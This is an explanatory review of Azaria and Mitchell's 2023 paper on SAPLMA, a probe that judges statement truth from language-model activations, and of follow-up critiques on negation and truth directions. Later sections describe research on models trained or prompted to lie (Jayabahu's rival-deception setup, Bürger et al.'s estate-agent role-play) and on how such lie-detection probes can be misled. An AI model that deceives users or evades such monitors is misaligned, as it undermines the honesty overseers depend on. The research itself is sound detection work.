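# Azaria and Mitchell's "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023)

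## The method: judging a statement from a language model's activations

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell claim that the numbers a model computes while it reads or writes a sentence carry information about whether the sentence is true. They trained a small classifier to judge statements from those numbers instead of from the text. It labelled 71% of statements correctly with one language model and 83% with another, compared with 50% for guessing.

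Azaria and Mitchell posted the paper on arXiv on 26 April 2023 and a revised version on 17 October. They published it that December in the Findings of EMNLP 2023, a natural language processing conference. The April version tests only one language model, Meta's OPT-6.7b. For the revision, they repeated the experiment with Meta's newer LLaMA2-7b, which produced the 83% figure. They also added another baseline, reported that two people had checked part of their data, and explained why they had not used an earlier method, Contrast-Consistent Search. Levinstein and Herrmann criticized the April version in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* at the end of June 2023, before the revision appeared.

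### Tokens, layers, activations and probes

A language model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The earth is round." becomes five tokens, counting the full stop. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of processing steps called layers. OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b have 32 layers each, and every layer computes a new list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, for each token. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the latest token to give a probability to each token that might come next. To write text, it picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

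Information moves only forwards through the sentence. When a layer computes the activations for "earth", it can use the previous layer's activations for "The" and "earth" but not for "is" or "round", so the result is the same whether the sentence ends in "round" or "flat". Levinstein and Herrmann give this as the reason for taking activations from the end of the sentence, since that is the only place the model can store a judgement about the whole statement, if it computes one.

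People can't interpret 4,096 numbers by looking at them, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from the numbers, in this case whether a statement is true. They feed the language model many statements whose truth they know, save the activations, and adjust the probe until its output matches the known answers. The probe's input is only the activations, not the words. If it then does well on new statements, the activations must contain information that predicts whether a statement is true, though the language model may not use it.

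### Why the information might be there, and why models still write falsehoods

Azaria and Mitchell expected a model's activations to reflect whether a statement is true. They argue that a model needs some representation of whether the last sentence was true to predict text well, because this changes what is likely to come next. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" will probably go on to mention that this is a misconception from the past, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to turn to the other planets. A model will predict both continuations better if its activations differ between the two cases, and a probe could detect that difference.

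This argument gives a reason to look, but it doesn't establish what one will find. A model could get this pair right just because the first sentence appears mostly in writing about the history of astronomy. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had started from a similar premise, that truth is a useful feature for many tasks. They wrote that for their method to work, the model must be able to evaluate the statement and must actually do so while processing it, and that it is not clear when these conditions hold.

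Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model may write a falsehood even if its activations contain the information that it is false, mainly because the model writes one token at a time and cannot take any back. Pluto used to be considered the smallest planet, so "smallest" is a plausible word after "Pluto is the". Once the model has written it, few true endings remain. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 finished the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false, since Pluto is one of the two largest dwarf planets. Azaria and Mitchell suggest "smallest body ever classified as a planet" as a true description, but even that is doubtful, because astronomers in the early nineteenth century counted the much smaller Ceres as a planet.

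Azaria and Mitchell give a second example, about Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. Morocco is a kingdom, so a model that has already written that the town lies in "the republic of" can no longer name the right country, and it ends up with Niger. A model may also begin a sentence about the town's population without having the figure, and then it has to guess. A probe could well find a sign of the mistake in the activations after the sentence about Pluto, but there may be no such sign after the guess about the population, since the model never had the right number.

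A false completion can also be the most probable one when a sentence has many correct completions and only a few incorrect ones, because the correct ones split the probability. If ten true wordings have a probability of 6% each and one false wording has 10%, the model puts 60% on the truth in total, but the most probable sentence is the false one.

Some false statements also arise by chance, because systems commonly draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. A false continuation with a probability of 5% will appear about one time in twenty. Chance cannot be the whole explanation, because Azaria and Mitchell noted in the April version that models commonly produce false information even when they always take the most probable token. None of these mechanisms requires an intention to deceive, so the title uses "lying" loosely.

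### The True-False dataset

To train a probe, Azaria and Mitchell needed clearly true and clearly false sentences about subjects covered in a language model's training text, divided into several separate topics. They found no such dataset. FEVER, an existing dataset for fact-checking research, is designed for judging whether a given passage supports a claim, and it isn't divided into topics. So they made and released their own, the True-False dataset, which has 6,084 statements on six topics. The false statements in the table below come from their paper and from Levinstein and Herrmann's.

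| Topic | Statements | Source of the facts | A false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | simplemaps | Rome is the name of a country. |
| Inventions | 876 | Wikipedia's list of inventors | Alan Turing invented the power loom. |
| Chemical elements | 930 | PubChem's periodic table | Indium is in the Lanthanide group. |
| Animals | 1,008 | National Geographic Kids | The hyena has a freshwater habitat. |
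| Companies | 1,200 | Forbes Global 2000, top 200 | Lowe's engages in the provision of telecommunication services. |
| Scientific facts | 612 | ChatGPT | Ice sinks in water due to its higher density. |

For every topic except scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell began with a table of properties. The row for hydrogen, for example, gives its atomic number, symbol and standard state. They used a template to turn an entry into a true sentence, such as one saying that hydrogen's atomic number is 1. To make a false sentence, they took the value from another row picked at random, so the sentence might say that hydrogen's atomic number is 34. If the other row had the same value, they drew again.

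To collect scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT to list well-known ones and then give the opposite of each. One true statement was that the sky is often cloudy when it is going to rain, and the false version was that it is often clear. Two people verified the statements, and Azaria and Mitchell removed the 48 facts that either person questioned.

Random swapping takes little effort and leaves little doubt about the labels, but it produces some very odd falsehoods, such as a whale that has a long snout and digs for termites. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* They cite a zebra that flies, and argue that such trivial errors are unlike the subtle ones that matter in practice. They also object that the templates make the sentences rigid, and that the statements are not equally hard to judge, because some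 properties have very few possible values (an element is a solid, a liquid or a gas) while a city could be in any of a long list of countries. The dataset also takes no account of whether a given language model has learned the fact in question, and a model cannot be expected to recognise an error about something it never learned. A smaller problem is that the code, which Azaria and Mitchell supplied on request, generates a different dataset each time because it picks the false values without a fixed random seed. Servedio and colleagues therefore used the released file.

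### SAPLMA step by step

Azaria and Mitchell named the probe they trained on these statements SAPLMA, for Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations. The language model reads each statement by itself. For the five tokens of "The earth is round." it computes 160 lists of activations, 32 for each token, and SAPLMA uses only the last token's list from one chosen layer. Azaria and Mitchell mention the choice of token only in a remark about future work, and Servedio and colleagues confirmed it by inspecting the code. The last token in these statements is the full stop. When Levinstein and Herrmann built their own version of the probe, they compared the full stop with the word before it and found that the choice made little difference.

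It was less clear which layer to read. The last layer should contain the information, but it mainly prepares the next token, and layers near the input probably process lower-level features of the text. Azaria and Mitchell therefore trained a separate probe on each of five layers (the 16th, 20th, 24th, 28th and 32nd).

The 4,096 numbers from the chosen layer enter a feedforward neural network, a network in which each stage passes its results only to the next. It has three hidden layers of its own, with 256, 128 and 64 units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving each a weight, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. A final unit forms one more weighted sum, z, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

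score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score above 0.5 counts as "true". The probe has about 1.1 million adjustable weights, compared with 6.7 billion in OPT-6.7b. Over 90% of the probe's weights are in its first stage.

The probe starts with random weights. It scores a statement, and Adam, a standard optimisation procedure, adjusts the probe's weights to move the score towards the correct label, 1 for true and 0 for false. The language model does not change. SAPLMA trains for five epochs, or five passes through the training statements. Azaria and Mitchell did not tune any of these settings for the task. They trained each probe three times from different random weights and report the average accuracy. With six topics, five layers and three runs of each, they trained 90 probes for each language model.

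Because the probe is small, it could run alongside a language model with little extra computation. Azaria and Mitchell imagine a system that marks a statement when the probe's score is low, or deletes it and writes another. Longer answers would complicate this, since the activations at the end of a sentence also reflect the sentences before it, some of which may be true and others false. They suggest subtracting the activations at the end of the previous statement, and training the probe on these differences as well.

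### Training on five topics and testing on the sixth

A probe with a million weights, trained on some five thousand statements, could do well without relying on any judgement by the language model. If it had trained on statements about cities, it might have learned which activations go with which countries and used that to recognise correct pairings of city and country. Azaria and Mitchell therefore tested each probe on a topic that they had left out of its training. The probe tested on animals, for example, trained on 5,076 statements about the other five topics, and what it learned about Aruba or the inventor of COBOL doesn't help it judge what a llama eats. If it still does better than guessing, it must rely on something that true statements have in common across topics. Azaria and Mitchell take this to be the model's own "belief" about the statement.

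Testing on a held-out topic mostly rules out the possibility that the classifier relies on memorised subject matter, although cities and companies overlap a little because both include statements that match a name to a country. It is weaker evidence that the classifier detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell produced the falsehoods in five of the six topics by the same kind of random swap, so any oddity that swapped sentences share would carry over to a held-out topic just as well.

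SAPLMA also needs labels, and a method without them already existed. Burns and colleagues had introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, in December 2022. It starts from a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and attaches each answer in turn, so that one of the two resulting texts is true and the other false. The language model reads both. From the activations of each text CCS subtracts the average for all texts with the same answer, to keep the probe from merely detecting the word "yes". The probe then gives the two texts scores, p(yes) and p(no), and training makes the following sum as small as possible:

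[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its denial should. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the two scores towards zero. Neither term uses the right answer to the question.

Azaria and Mitchell judged CCS unsuitable for checking statements as a model writes them, because it requires rephrasing every statement as a question and running the model on two versions of it. They also object that CCS needs training data from the same topic as the test, and that it improves on simply asking the model by only about 4%, against nearly 20% for SAPLMA. The extra work is a real drawback, but the objection about training data is too strong. Burns and colleagues trained and tested CCS on every pair of their ten datasets, and in most cases the transferred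 probe was competitive with one trained on the test dataset itself. A probe trained only on the sentiment of Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on transfer, slightly more than CCS averaged without transfer. The two improvements come from different language models, tasks and baselines, so comparing them is only weak evidence that SAPLMA is better.

Unlike SAPLMA, CCS trains its probe to treat a statement and its negation as opposites. SAPLMA learns from single labeled statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann observe that few statements in the True-False dataset contain negations or other logical combinations from which it could have learned this relationship.

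## What the paper measured and what its authors concluded

### Accuracy on topics left out of training

Azaria and Mitchell's probes had the highest average accuracy at layer 20 of OPT-6.7b and layer 16 of LLaMA2-7b. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the probes at those layers on each topic after training on the other five, alongside three simpler baseline methods. Guessing would give about 50%.

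| Held-out topic | SAPLMA, LLaMA2-7b | SAPLMA, OPT-6.7b | Probe on BERT | Few-shot prompt, OPT-6.7b | "It is true that", OPT-6.7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92.2 | 81.3 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 52.3 |
| Inventions | 89.4 | 72.7 | 55.4 | 48.0 | 50.7 |
| Chemical elements | 69.4 | 62.0 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Animals | 77.7 | 60.6 | 52.3 | 56.5 | 48.5 |
| Companies | 86.6 | 81.2 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 68.8 |
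| Scientific facts | 82.5 | 68.2 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 58.4 |
| Average | 83.0 | 71.0 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 55.9 |

The advantage over the baselines varied in size by layer but was present at every layer tested. Among the five OPT-6.7b layers, the last had the lowest average accuracy, 64.5%. With LLaMA2-7b, accuracy fell steadily from 83.0% at layer 16 to 71.1% at the last layer. Layer 16 was the earliest that Azaria and Mitchell tried, so an earlier layer might have done better.

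The probe's accuracy differs a good deal by topic. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the training text of both models contains a lot about cities and companies and less about chemical elements and the rarer animals, but they didn't check this against the training text. The overlap between cities and companies may also have raised accuracy on those two topics, because the probe trains on one when it is tested on the other.

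### What the baselines rule out

BERT is an older and much smaller language model from Google. Azaria and Mitchell trained a network of the same design as SAPLMA on the numbers BERT produces for each sentence, and its accuracy averaged 54.3%. If true and false statements differed in some obvious feature of their wording, this network would probably have detected it too. The result doesn't exclude subtler differences. For example, a larger model's internal values may reflect how odd it is to write about a termite-eating whale, even if BERT's don't, and an odd statement isn't necessarily false.

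The next baseline was to ask the model directly. When Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT-6.7b whether a statement was true without giving it any examples (zero-shot prompting), accuracy never exceeded 52%. They then tried few-shot prompting, putting three or five labelled statements before the test statement, and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next token. OPT-6.7b tended to give "true" the higher probability, so they divided the probability of "true" by that of "false" and counted the answer as "true" if the ratio was above average. Average accuracy was 54% with either three or five examples, even though the examples came from the same topic as the test statements, an advantage SAPLMA did not have.

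SAPLMA therefore recovers information that a user could not have got by asking the model. This does not explain why asking failed. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that a model can answer "Is this sentence grammatical?" only if it can also answer questions and has learned what "grammatical" means, so direct questions underestimate its grasp of grammar. Asking a small model like OPT-6.7b whether a statement is true or false could underestimate its grasp of truth in the same way.

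For the last baseline, Azaria and Mitchell placed each statement once after "It is true that" and once after "It is false that", and checked which opening made the words of the statement more probable. Because the statement is the same both times, its length and the rarity of its words cancel out. The method averaged 55.9% accuracy, so the model's word probabilities are of little use for telling true statements from false ones even after this correction. Accuracy was higher for statements about companies, at 68.8%, and without them the average falls to about 53%.

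Azaria and Mitchell ran both prompting baselines only with OPT-6.7b. LLaMA2-7b is the better model and might also have answered direct questions better, so the paper doesn't show how much higher the classifier's 83% accuracy with LLaMA2-7b is than the accuracy of prompting that model.

### The check with shuffled labels

A probe can also score highly by memorising its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model, and then trained them again with a randomly chosen label for each word. One probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, so the first figure is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

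Azaria and Mitchell tested whether their probe could memorise its training data. The probe for layer 20 of OPT-6.7b averaged 86.4% accuracy on the statements it was trained on, but only 62.5% when they shuffled the true and false labels at random. They conclude that the probe cannot fully memorise the data and must be using some structure in it.

This makes pure memorisation unlikely, at least over five passes through the data. A network with 1.1 million weights could probably memorise more with longer training. The check also cannot identify the structure that the probe uses, which could be truth or anything else correlated with the labels. Some of what the probe learned was specific to its training topics, since accuracy fell from 86.4% on the training statements to 71.0% on a new topic.

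### Statements that OPT-6.7b wrote itself

SAPLMA is meant to catch a model's own errors, but the True-False dataset contains none, so Azaria and Mitchell made a smaller test set from text the model wrote. They gave OPT-6.7b a true statement from outside the dataset and had it write the next one, always taking the most probable token. They discarded sentences that made no factual claim, such as one about not being familiar with the Japanese versions of some games. Three people checked the remaining 245 statements by searching the web. They agreed on 97.8% of the labels on average, and the majority decided the rest. In the final labels, 48.6% of the statements were true.

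Azaria and Mitchell trained the probes for this test on all six topics of the True-False dataset, 14 times for each layer. The probes on layer 28, the best layer in this test, labelled 63.6% of the statements correctly, compared with about 50% for few-shot prompting and 51% for the probe on BERT. Azaria and Mitchell had expected a result closer to the 81% for cities and companies, since a model should write mostly about things its training text covers.

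Some of the probe's errors came from the threshold, the score above which a statement counts as true. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe classified about 70% of the statements as true. Fewer than half were true, so at least a fifth of its classifications had to be wrong. The results look better when measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUC is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. For layer 28 it was 0.761, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the statements to find a better threshold and tested the probes on the other 70%. The new threshold for layer 28 averaged 0.88, and accuracy rose to 71.3%.

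Azaria and Mitchell take the higher threshold as some confirmation that the truth of these statements is more subjective. For example, all three judges marked as false the statement that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, though Azaria and Mitchell note that this is true in winter. They also mention the possibility that the probe labels as true any sentence that seems plausible. The AUC is some evidence against this, because true sentences still tended to score higher than false ones. OPT-6.7b had generated all of them by choosing its most probable tokens, so none should have been very implausible by the model's own probabilities. The false sentences also weren't made by swapping values between rows of a table. The second experiment, though small, is therefore better evidence than the first that the probe detects something besides quirks of the dataset.

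Azaria and Mitchell also gave the 245 statements to GPT-4, thirty at a time, and asked it to write "true" or "false" after each. Its answers matched the human labels for 84.4% of the statements. GPT-4 is a far stronger model, so this comparison has no bearing on what OPT-6.7b's activations contain. But for checking facts, asking GPT-4 was more accurate than probing OPT-6.7b.

### The choice of layer and threshold

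The best layer of OPT-6.7b changed between the two experiments.

| Layer | True-False dataset: accuracy | Model's own statements: accuracy at 0.5 | Model's own statements: AUC | Model's own statements: accuracy with tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 55.7% | 0.661 | 65.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 60.3% | 0.718 | 65.9% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 61.3% | 0.744 | 69.9% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 63.6% | 0.761 | 71.3% |
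| 32 (last) | 64.5% | 61.9% | 0.759 | 70.5% |

Azaria and Mitchell call the change "somewhat perplexing" and do not explain it. The change matters because they had no separate data for choosing a layer. In each experiment they compared all five layers on the test statements and then picked out the best, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

In the first experiment this probably made little difference. If Azaria and Mitchell had chosen the layer for each topic using only the results for the other five, they would have picked layer 20 every time for OPT-6.7b and layer 16 every time for LLaMA2-7b, so the averages would have been the same.

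The results of the second experiment are less secure because they depend on the choice of layer. Someone who had to choose before seeing the new statements would have kept layer 20, which did best in the first experiment. Azaria and Mitchell don't make this comparison, but their figures imply that accuracy would have been 60.3% instead of 63.6% at the usual threshold, and 65.9% instead of 71.3% after tuning the threshold. The second difference amounts to about nine of the roughly 170 statements left for testing.

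Azaria and Mitchell report that layer 28 differs statistically significantly from the others. If that test compared the 14 training runs, as seems likely, it shows that the ranking of the layers doesn't depend on the random starting weights. But all the runs used the same statements, so the ranking could still change with a new set. When Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment on these 245 statements, the last layer did slightly better than layer 28 after tuning.

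Later users of SAPLMA have chosen the layer more carefully. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) chooses it on the original statements and uses the same layer for altered versions of them, and *LUMOS* (2026) chooses it on a separate development set.

The threshold is the harder problem in practice, because 0.88 came from labelled statements of the same kind the probe would judge. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that, with probes for medical answers, a threshold tuned on one style of writing did not carry over to another, even where the AUC did. A developer using SAPLMA would thus need people to check a sample of the model's output first, and perhaps again whenever the kind of text changed.

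### Why sentence probability is a poor guide to truth

If true sentences were simply more probable than false ones, no probe would be necessary. A language model gives a sentence a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Every further token multiplies the result by a number below one, so long sentences come out as improbable, and so do sentences with rare words. Azaria and Mitchell illustrate this with a pair of statements about water:

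| Statement | Label | Probability (OPT-6.7b) | SAPLMA score (layer 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O is water, which is essential for humans | True | 6.64 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.90 |
| Humans don't need water | False | 2.65 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |

The false statement is about 400,000 times as probable as the true one, mostly because it is shorter. A spelling mistake has an even larger effect. "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" is nearly 200 billion times as probable as the same sentence with the name misspelled "Duarnt". SAPLMA still scores the misspelled version at 0.71.

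Azaria and Mitchell accept that probability may help to decide which of two similar sentences is true. For example, the sentence calling Durant a basketball player is more probable than the one calling him a baseball player. Hu and colleagues explain why the sentences must be similar. They argue that a sentence's probability depends on how likely people are to want to express its message, as well as on whether it is grammatical. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same message can therefore isolate the effect of grammar. The effect of truth can't be fully isolated this way, because a true sentence and a false one always have different messages, and people may well write the false one more often. In Azaria and Mitchell's examples, "Harry Potter is real" is six times as probable as "Harry Potter is fictional".

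These examples come from a table that compares the two measures. Azaria and Mitchell write that it has 14 statements, but it lists 17. At a threshold of 0.5, SAPLMA gets 16 right and misses only "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player. At 0.88, the tuned threshold for the same layer, it would reject five of the ten true statements and get 12 of the 17 right. The table has two negated statements, both false, so a probe that gave a low score to anything with "not" in it would get both right.

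Seventeen statements are enough to show that sentence probability sometimes fails to indicate whether a statement is true, but too few to estimate how often it fails. Azaria and Mitchell don't report how well sentence probability performs on the True-False dataset without the "It is true that" correction.

### Conclusions, proposed use and limitations

Azaria and Mitchell conclude that language models internally represent whether a statement is accurate, and that this representation is very different from the probability the models give the sentence. The baselines and examples support the claimed difference fairly well for OPT-6.7b. The accuracy figures don't fully support the claim that models represent whether a statement is accurate, because they don't establish that the probe detects truth itself.

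Azaria and Mitchell propose a system that would mark or delete statements that SAPLMA classifies as false. After each deletion, it would lower the probability of the words just used so that the model does not write the same sentence again. They defend a high threshold because they think it is better to flag a true statement than to pass on a false one. Even with tuning, SAPLMA misclassified almost three in ten of the model's own statements. Azaria and Mitchell expect the system to increase people's trust in language models, and planned an experiment to compare a group using a model with SAPLMA to a group using the model alone.

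Azaria and Mitchell's main stated limitation is that SAPLMA only classifies statements as true or false, when it may be more useful to know whether the model is confident. They suggest raising the threshold, which would require calibration (adjusting the scores so that, for instance, 80% of the statements scored 0.8 are true), or training several probes and calling a statement true only if nearly all of them classify it as true. They worked only in English, though they believe a probe trained in one language would work in another. They also warn that if a language model is biased against an ethnic group, the probe may pick up that bias when classifying statements.

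## Levinstein and Herrmann's negation test and the explanations for it

### Rebuilding the probe on a larger model

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann wanted to know whether language models have beliefs and how to measure them. In June 2023 they rebuilt SAPLMA with code and datasets that Azaria and Mitchell had shared. They used LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion weights and 60 layers, and took activations from layers 52, 56 and 60. They added a seventh topic, Capitals, with 10,000 statements also from Azaria and Mitchell. For each topic and layer, they trained ten probes and reported the accuracy of the best one, which gives slightly higher figures than the average that Azaria and Mitchell reported.

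The method worked well at first. When tested on a held-out topic from the original six, the probes averaged 77% to 80% accuracy, depending on the layer. Accuracy on Capitals was about 97%, partly because that topic overlaps with Cities. A faulty replication therefore does not explain the failure that followed.

### What happened when the statements contained "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would still give about 50% accuracy.

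They first tested probes trained only on the other six topics, without the negated statements. Then they trained new probes on all seven topics plus the negated statements from the other subject. For example, the training data for a new probe tested on negated facts included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with added training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, with added training |
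|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

The results for negated companies are not far from guessing, which on 550 statements would usually give between 46% and 54%. The results for negated facts are clearly worse than guessing. If the word "not" had no effect on a probe's scores, the probe would have got fewer than 20% right, because it would have misclassified the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. The negation therefore did affect the scores, but not enough to reverse them.

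The added training raised accuracy to between 53% and 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann found this surprisingly poor and concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other feature correlated with truth in the training data. The second test is weaker evidence than the first because the 550 negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves expected more negated examples to produce better probes.

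Azaria and Mitchell's own examples include two negated sentences, but both are false, so they could not have revealed the problem. The version of their paper published in December 2023 does not cite or address the criticism, although Levinstein and Herrmann thank Azaria for comments on their own paper. The criticism later appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, in an issue dated July 2025.

### Labels that fit more than one property

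Levinstein and Herrmann compare the failure to a known problem in image recognition. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to tell grass from sand and then call a cow on a beach a camel. A probe likewise learns to predict labels, and truth is only one of the properties that fit those labels. On the True-False dataset, "true and not negated", "commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community" would all fit about as well.

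More varied training data can rule out some of these properties. For instance, adding true negated statements rules out "true and not negated". But Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no dataset can rule out all of them, because people can only label statements whose truth is settled. People couldn't confidently label "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among settled statements, truth and common belief nearly always coincide. But people would most want the probe's help with statements they can't check themselves, and for those, truth and common belief may differ.

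Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested a simple case of this argument. A prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the true value or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true value, so a probe that follows the prescribed answer will rank the cases backwards when scored against the true value.

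Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals the false answer every time. Probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival conversations, so they were almost perfectly wrong. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the information about the true value was still there. The first set of probes had tracked something else.

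The paper acknowledges that the second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, and that the prompt states the secret value, so the probes may only be reading a retained copy of it. Perfect aliasing also makes a reversal possible without guaranteeing it, because identical labels don't determine which property a probe will follow. Two other models, versions of Llama and Mistral, gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value, yet the probes trained on allies still reached 0.815 and 0.969.

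### Negated statements in the training data

Negation can create the same ambiguity. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" link the same two closely associated names, but only the first is true. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could therefore detect association instead of truth, and it would then tend to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

Marks and Tegmark suggested this explanation in *The Geometry of Truth* (October 2023). They wrote simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", negated them, and had models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family read both versions. In layer 12 of the 13-billion-weight model, true and false affirmative statements separated along one direction in the space of activations, and true and false negated statements separated along a roughly perpendicular one. The two directions were opposite in earlier layers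 and lined up in later ones.

Marks and Tegmark found a similar reversal in the probabilities that the 70-billion-weight model gave to statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France a higher probability than any other country, although France makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the logarithm of its probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for their negated versions.

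If a probe trains on both the affirmative and negated versions of statements, association no longer predicts the label, so the probe has to rely on something else. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports that Marks and Tegmark's linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, generalized to other topics and new types of statement when the training data included negations. Probes trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones. It remained unclear whether the models had one truth direction for all statements or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements.

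### Two truth directions

Bürger and colleagues had LLaMA3-8B read statements on six topics, four of them taken from Azaria and Mitchell's data, in both affirmative and negated form. They described the activations at the end of each statement with this formula:

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the topic mean, the average of the activations for statements on the same topic, which Bürger and colleagues calculated separately for affirmative and negated statements. The label τ (tau) is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. t_G and t_P are directions, each a list of 4,096 numbers like the activations. Bürger and colleagues chose them to bring the formula as close as possible to the real activations.

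The first direction, t_G, is a general truth direction, because true statements lie further along it than false ones whether or not they contain "not". The second, t_P, depends on polarity, so true statements lie further along it than false ones when the statements are affirmative, but the order reverses when they are negated. The product τ·p is +1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed, so t_P behaves much like the association that Marks and Tegmark suggested.

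If all the training statements are affirmative, p is always +1 and the formula becomes μ + τ·(t_G + t_P). The two directions then appear in the training data only as a sum, so a probe cannot separate them.

For example, suppose that t_G and t_P are perpendicular, with lengths of 1 and 1.5. After subtracting μ, two numbers give a statement's position, one along each direction. A probe along the sum of the directions has weights of 1 and 1.5. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and classifies the statement as true if the total is above zero. A true negated statement has the position 1 along t_G and −1.5 along t_P, so its total is 1 × 1 + (−1.5) × 1.5 = −1.25, and the probe classifies it as false.

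| Statement | τ | p | Position along t_G and t_P | Score along t_G + t_P | Score along t_G alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | 1, 1.5 | +3.25 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | +1 | −1, −1.5 | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | +1 | −1 | 1, −1.5 | −1.25 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | −1 | −1, 1.5 | +1.25 | −1 |

The probe along the sum labels both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, while a probe along t_G alone labels all four correctly. Real activations scatter around these positions, so some negated statements would still fall on the correct side of zero, and accuracy on them would be below 50% but above 0%, as it was for the negated facts. If t_P were shorter than t_G, even the probe along the sum would tend to label negated statements correctly.

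The same example suggests why Levinstein and Herrmann's added training helped so little. If half of the training statements are negated, a probe that points from the average false statement to the average true one points along t_G, because the contributions of t_P cancel. If only 3% are negated, the probe points along t_G + 0.94·t_P, and a true negated statement still scores about −1.1. This can only be part of the explanation, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probe was a neural network and they used a different language model and different layers from Marks and Tegmark. Bürger and colleagues didn't test LLaMA 30b either.

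The two directions worked well on the models Bürger and colleagues did test. With LLaMA3-8B, the AUC along t_G was 0.98 for affirmative and negated statements together. When they trained an ordinary linear probe on affirmative and negated statements about five topics, it correctly labelled 94.6% of the statements about the sixth. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA2 and Mistral families. But the threshold remained a problem. Their own probe, TTPD, labelled about 200 false statements about cities as true, even though t_G separated the true and false ones perfectly. They also note that other kinds of statement may need more than two directions.

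Bürger and colleagues then tested TTPD on replies that LLaMA3-8B gave in role-plays. In one, an estate agent has to sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about pests. TTPD correctly classified 94% of 104 replies that were clearly lies or clearly truthful. But the model mostly lied when the scenario gave it a reason to and told the truth when it didn't, so a probe that detected the reason to lie would have done well too. When the model was honest despite having a reason to lie, TTPD classified 82% of its replies correctly on average, which is encouraging, but there were only six such replies.

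### What a belief would require besides accuracy

Even a probe that handled negation perfectly might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts share prices using advice from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster predicts the opposite of whatever the uncle says, so the predictions are accurate and depend entirely on his advice, but they aren't his beliefs. A probe may use the model's activations in the same way, because training adjusts it to match the labels, not the model's beliefs. A score of 0.8 therefore needn't mean that the model is 80% confident.

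They suggest using statements with known odds to study confidence. For example, a prompt could describe an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones. The statement that a randomly drawn ball is purple would then have the label 0.4, instead of true or false.

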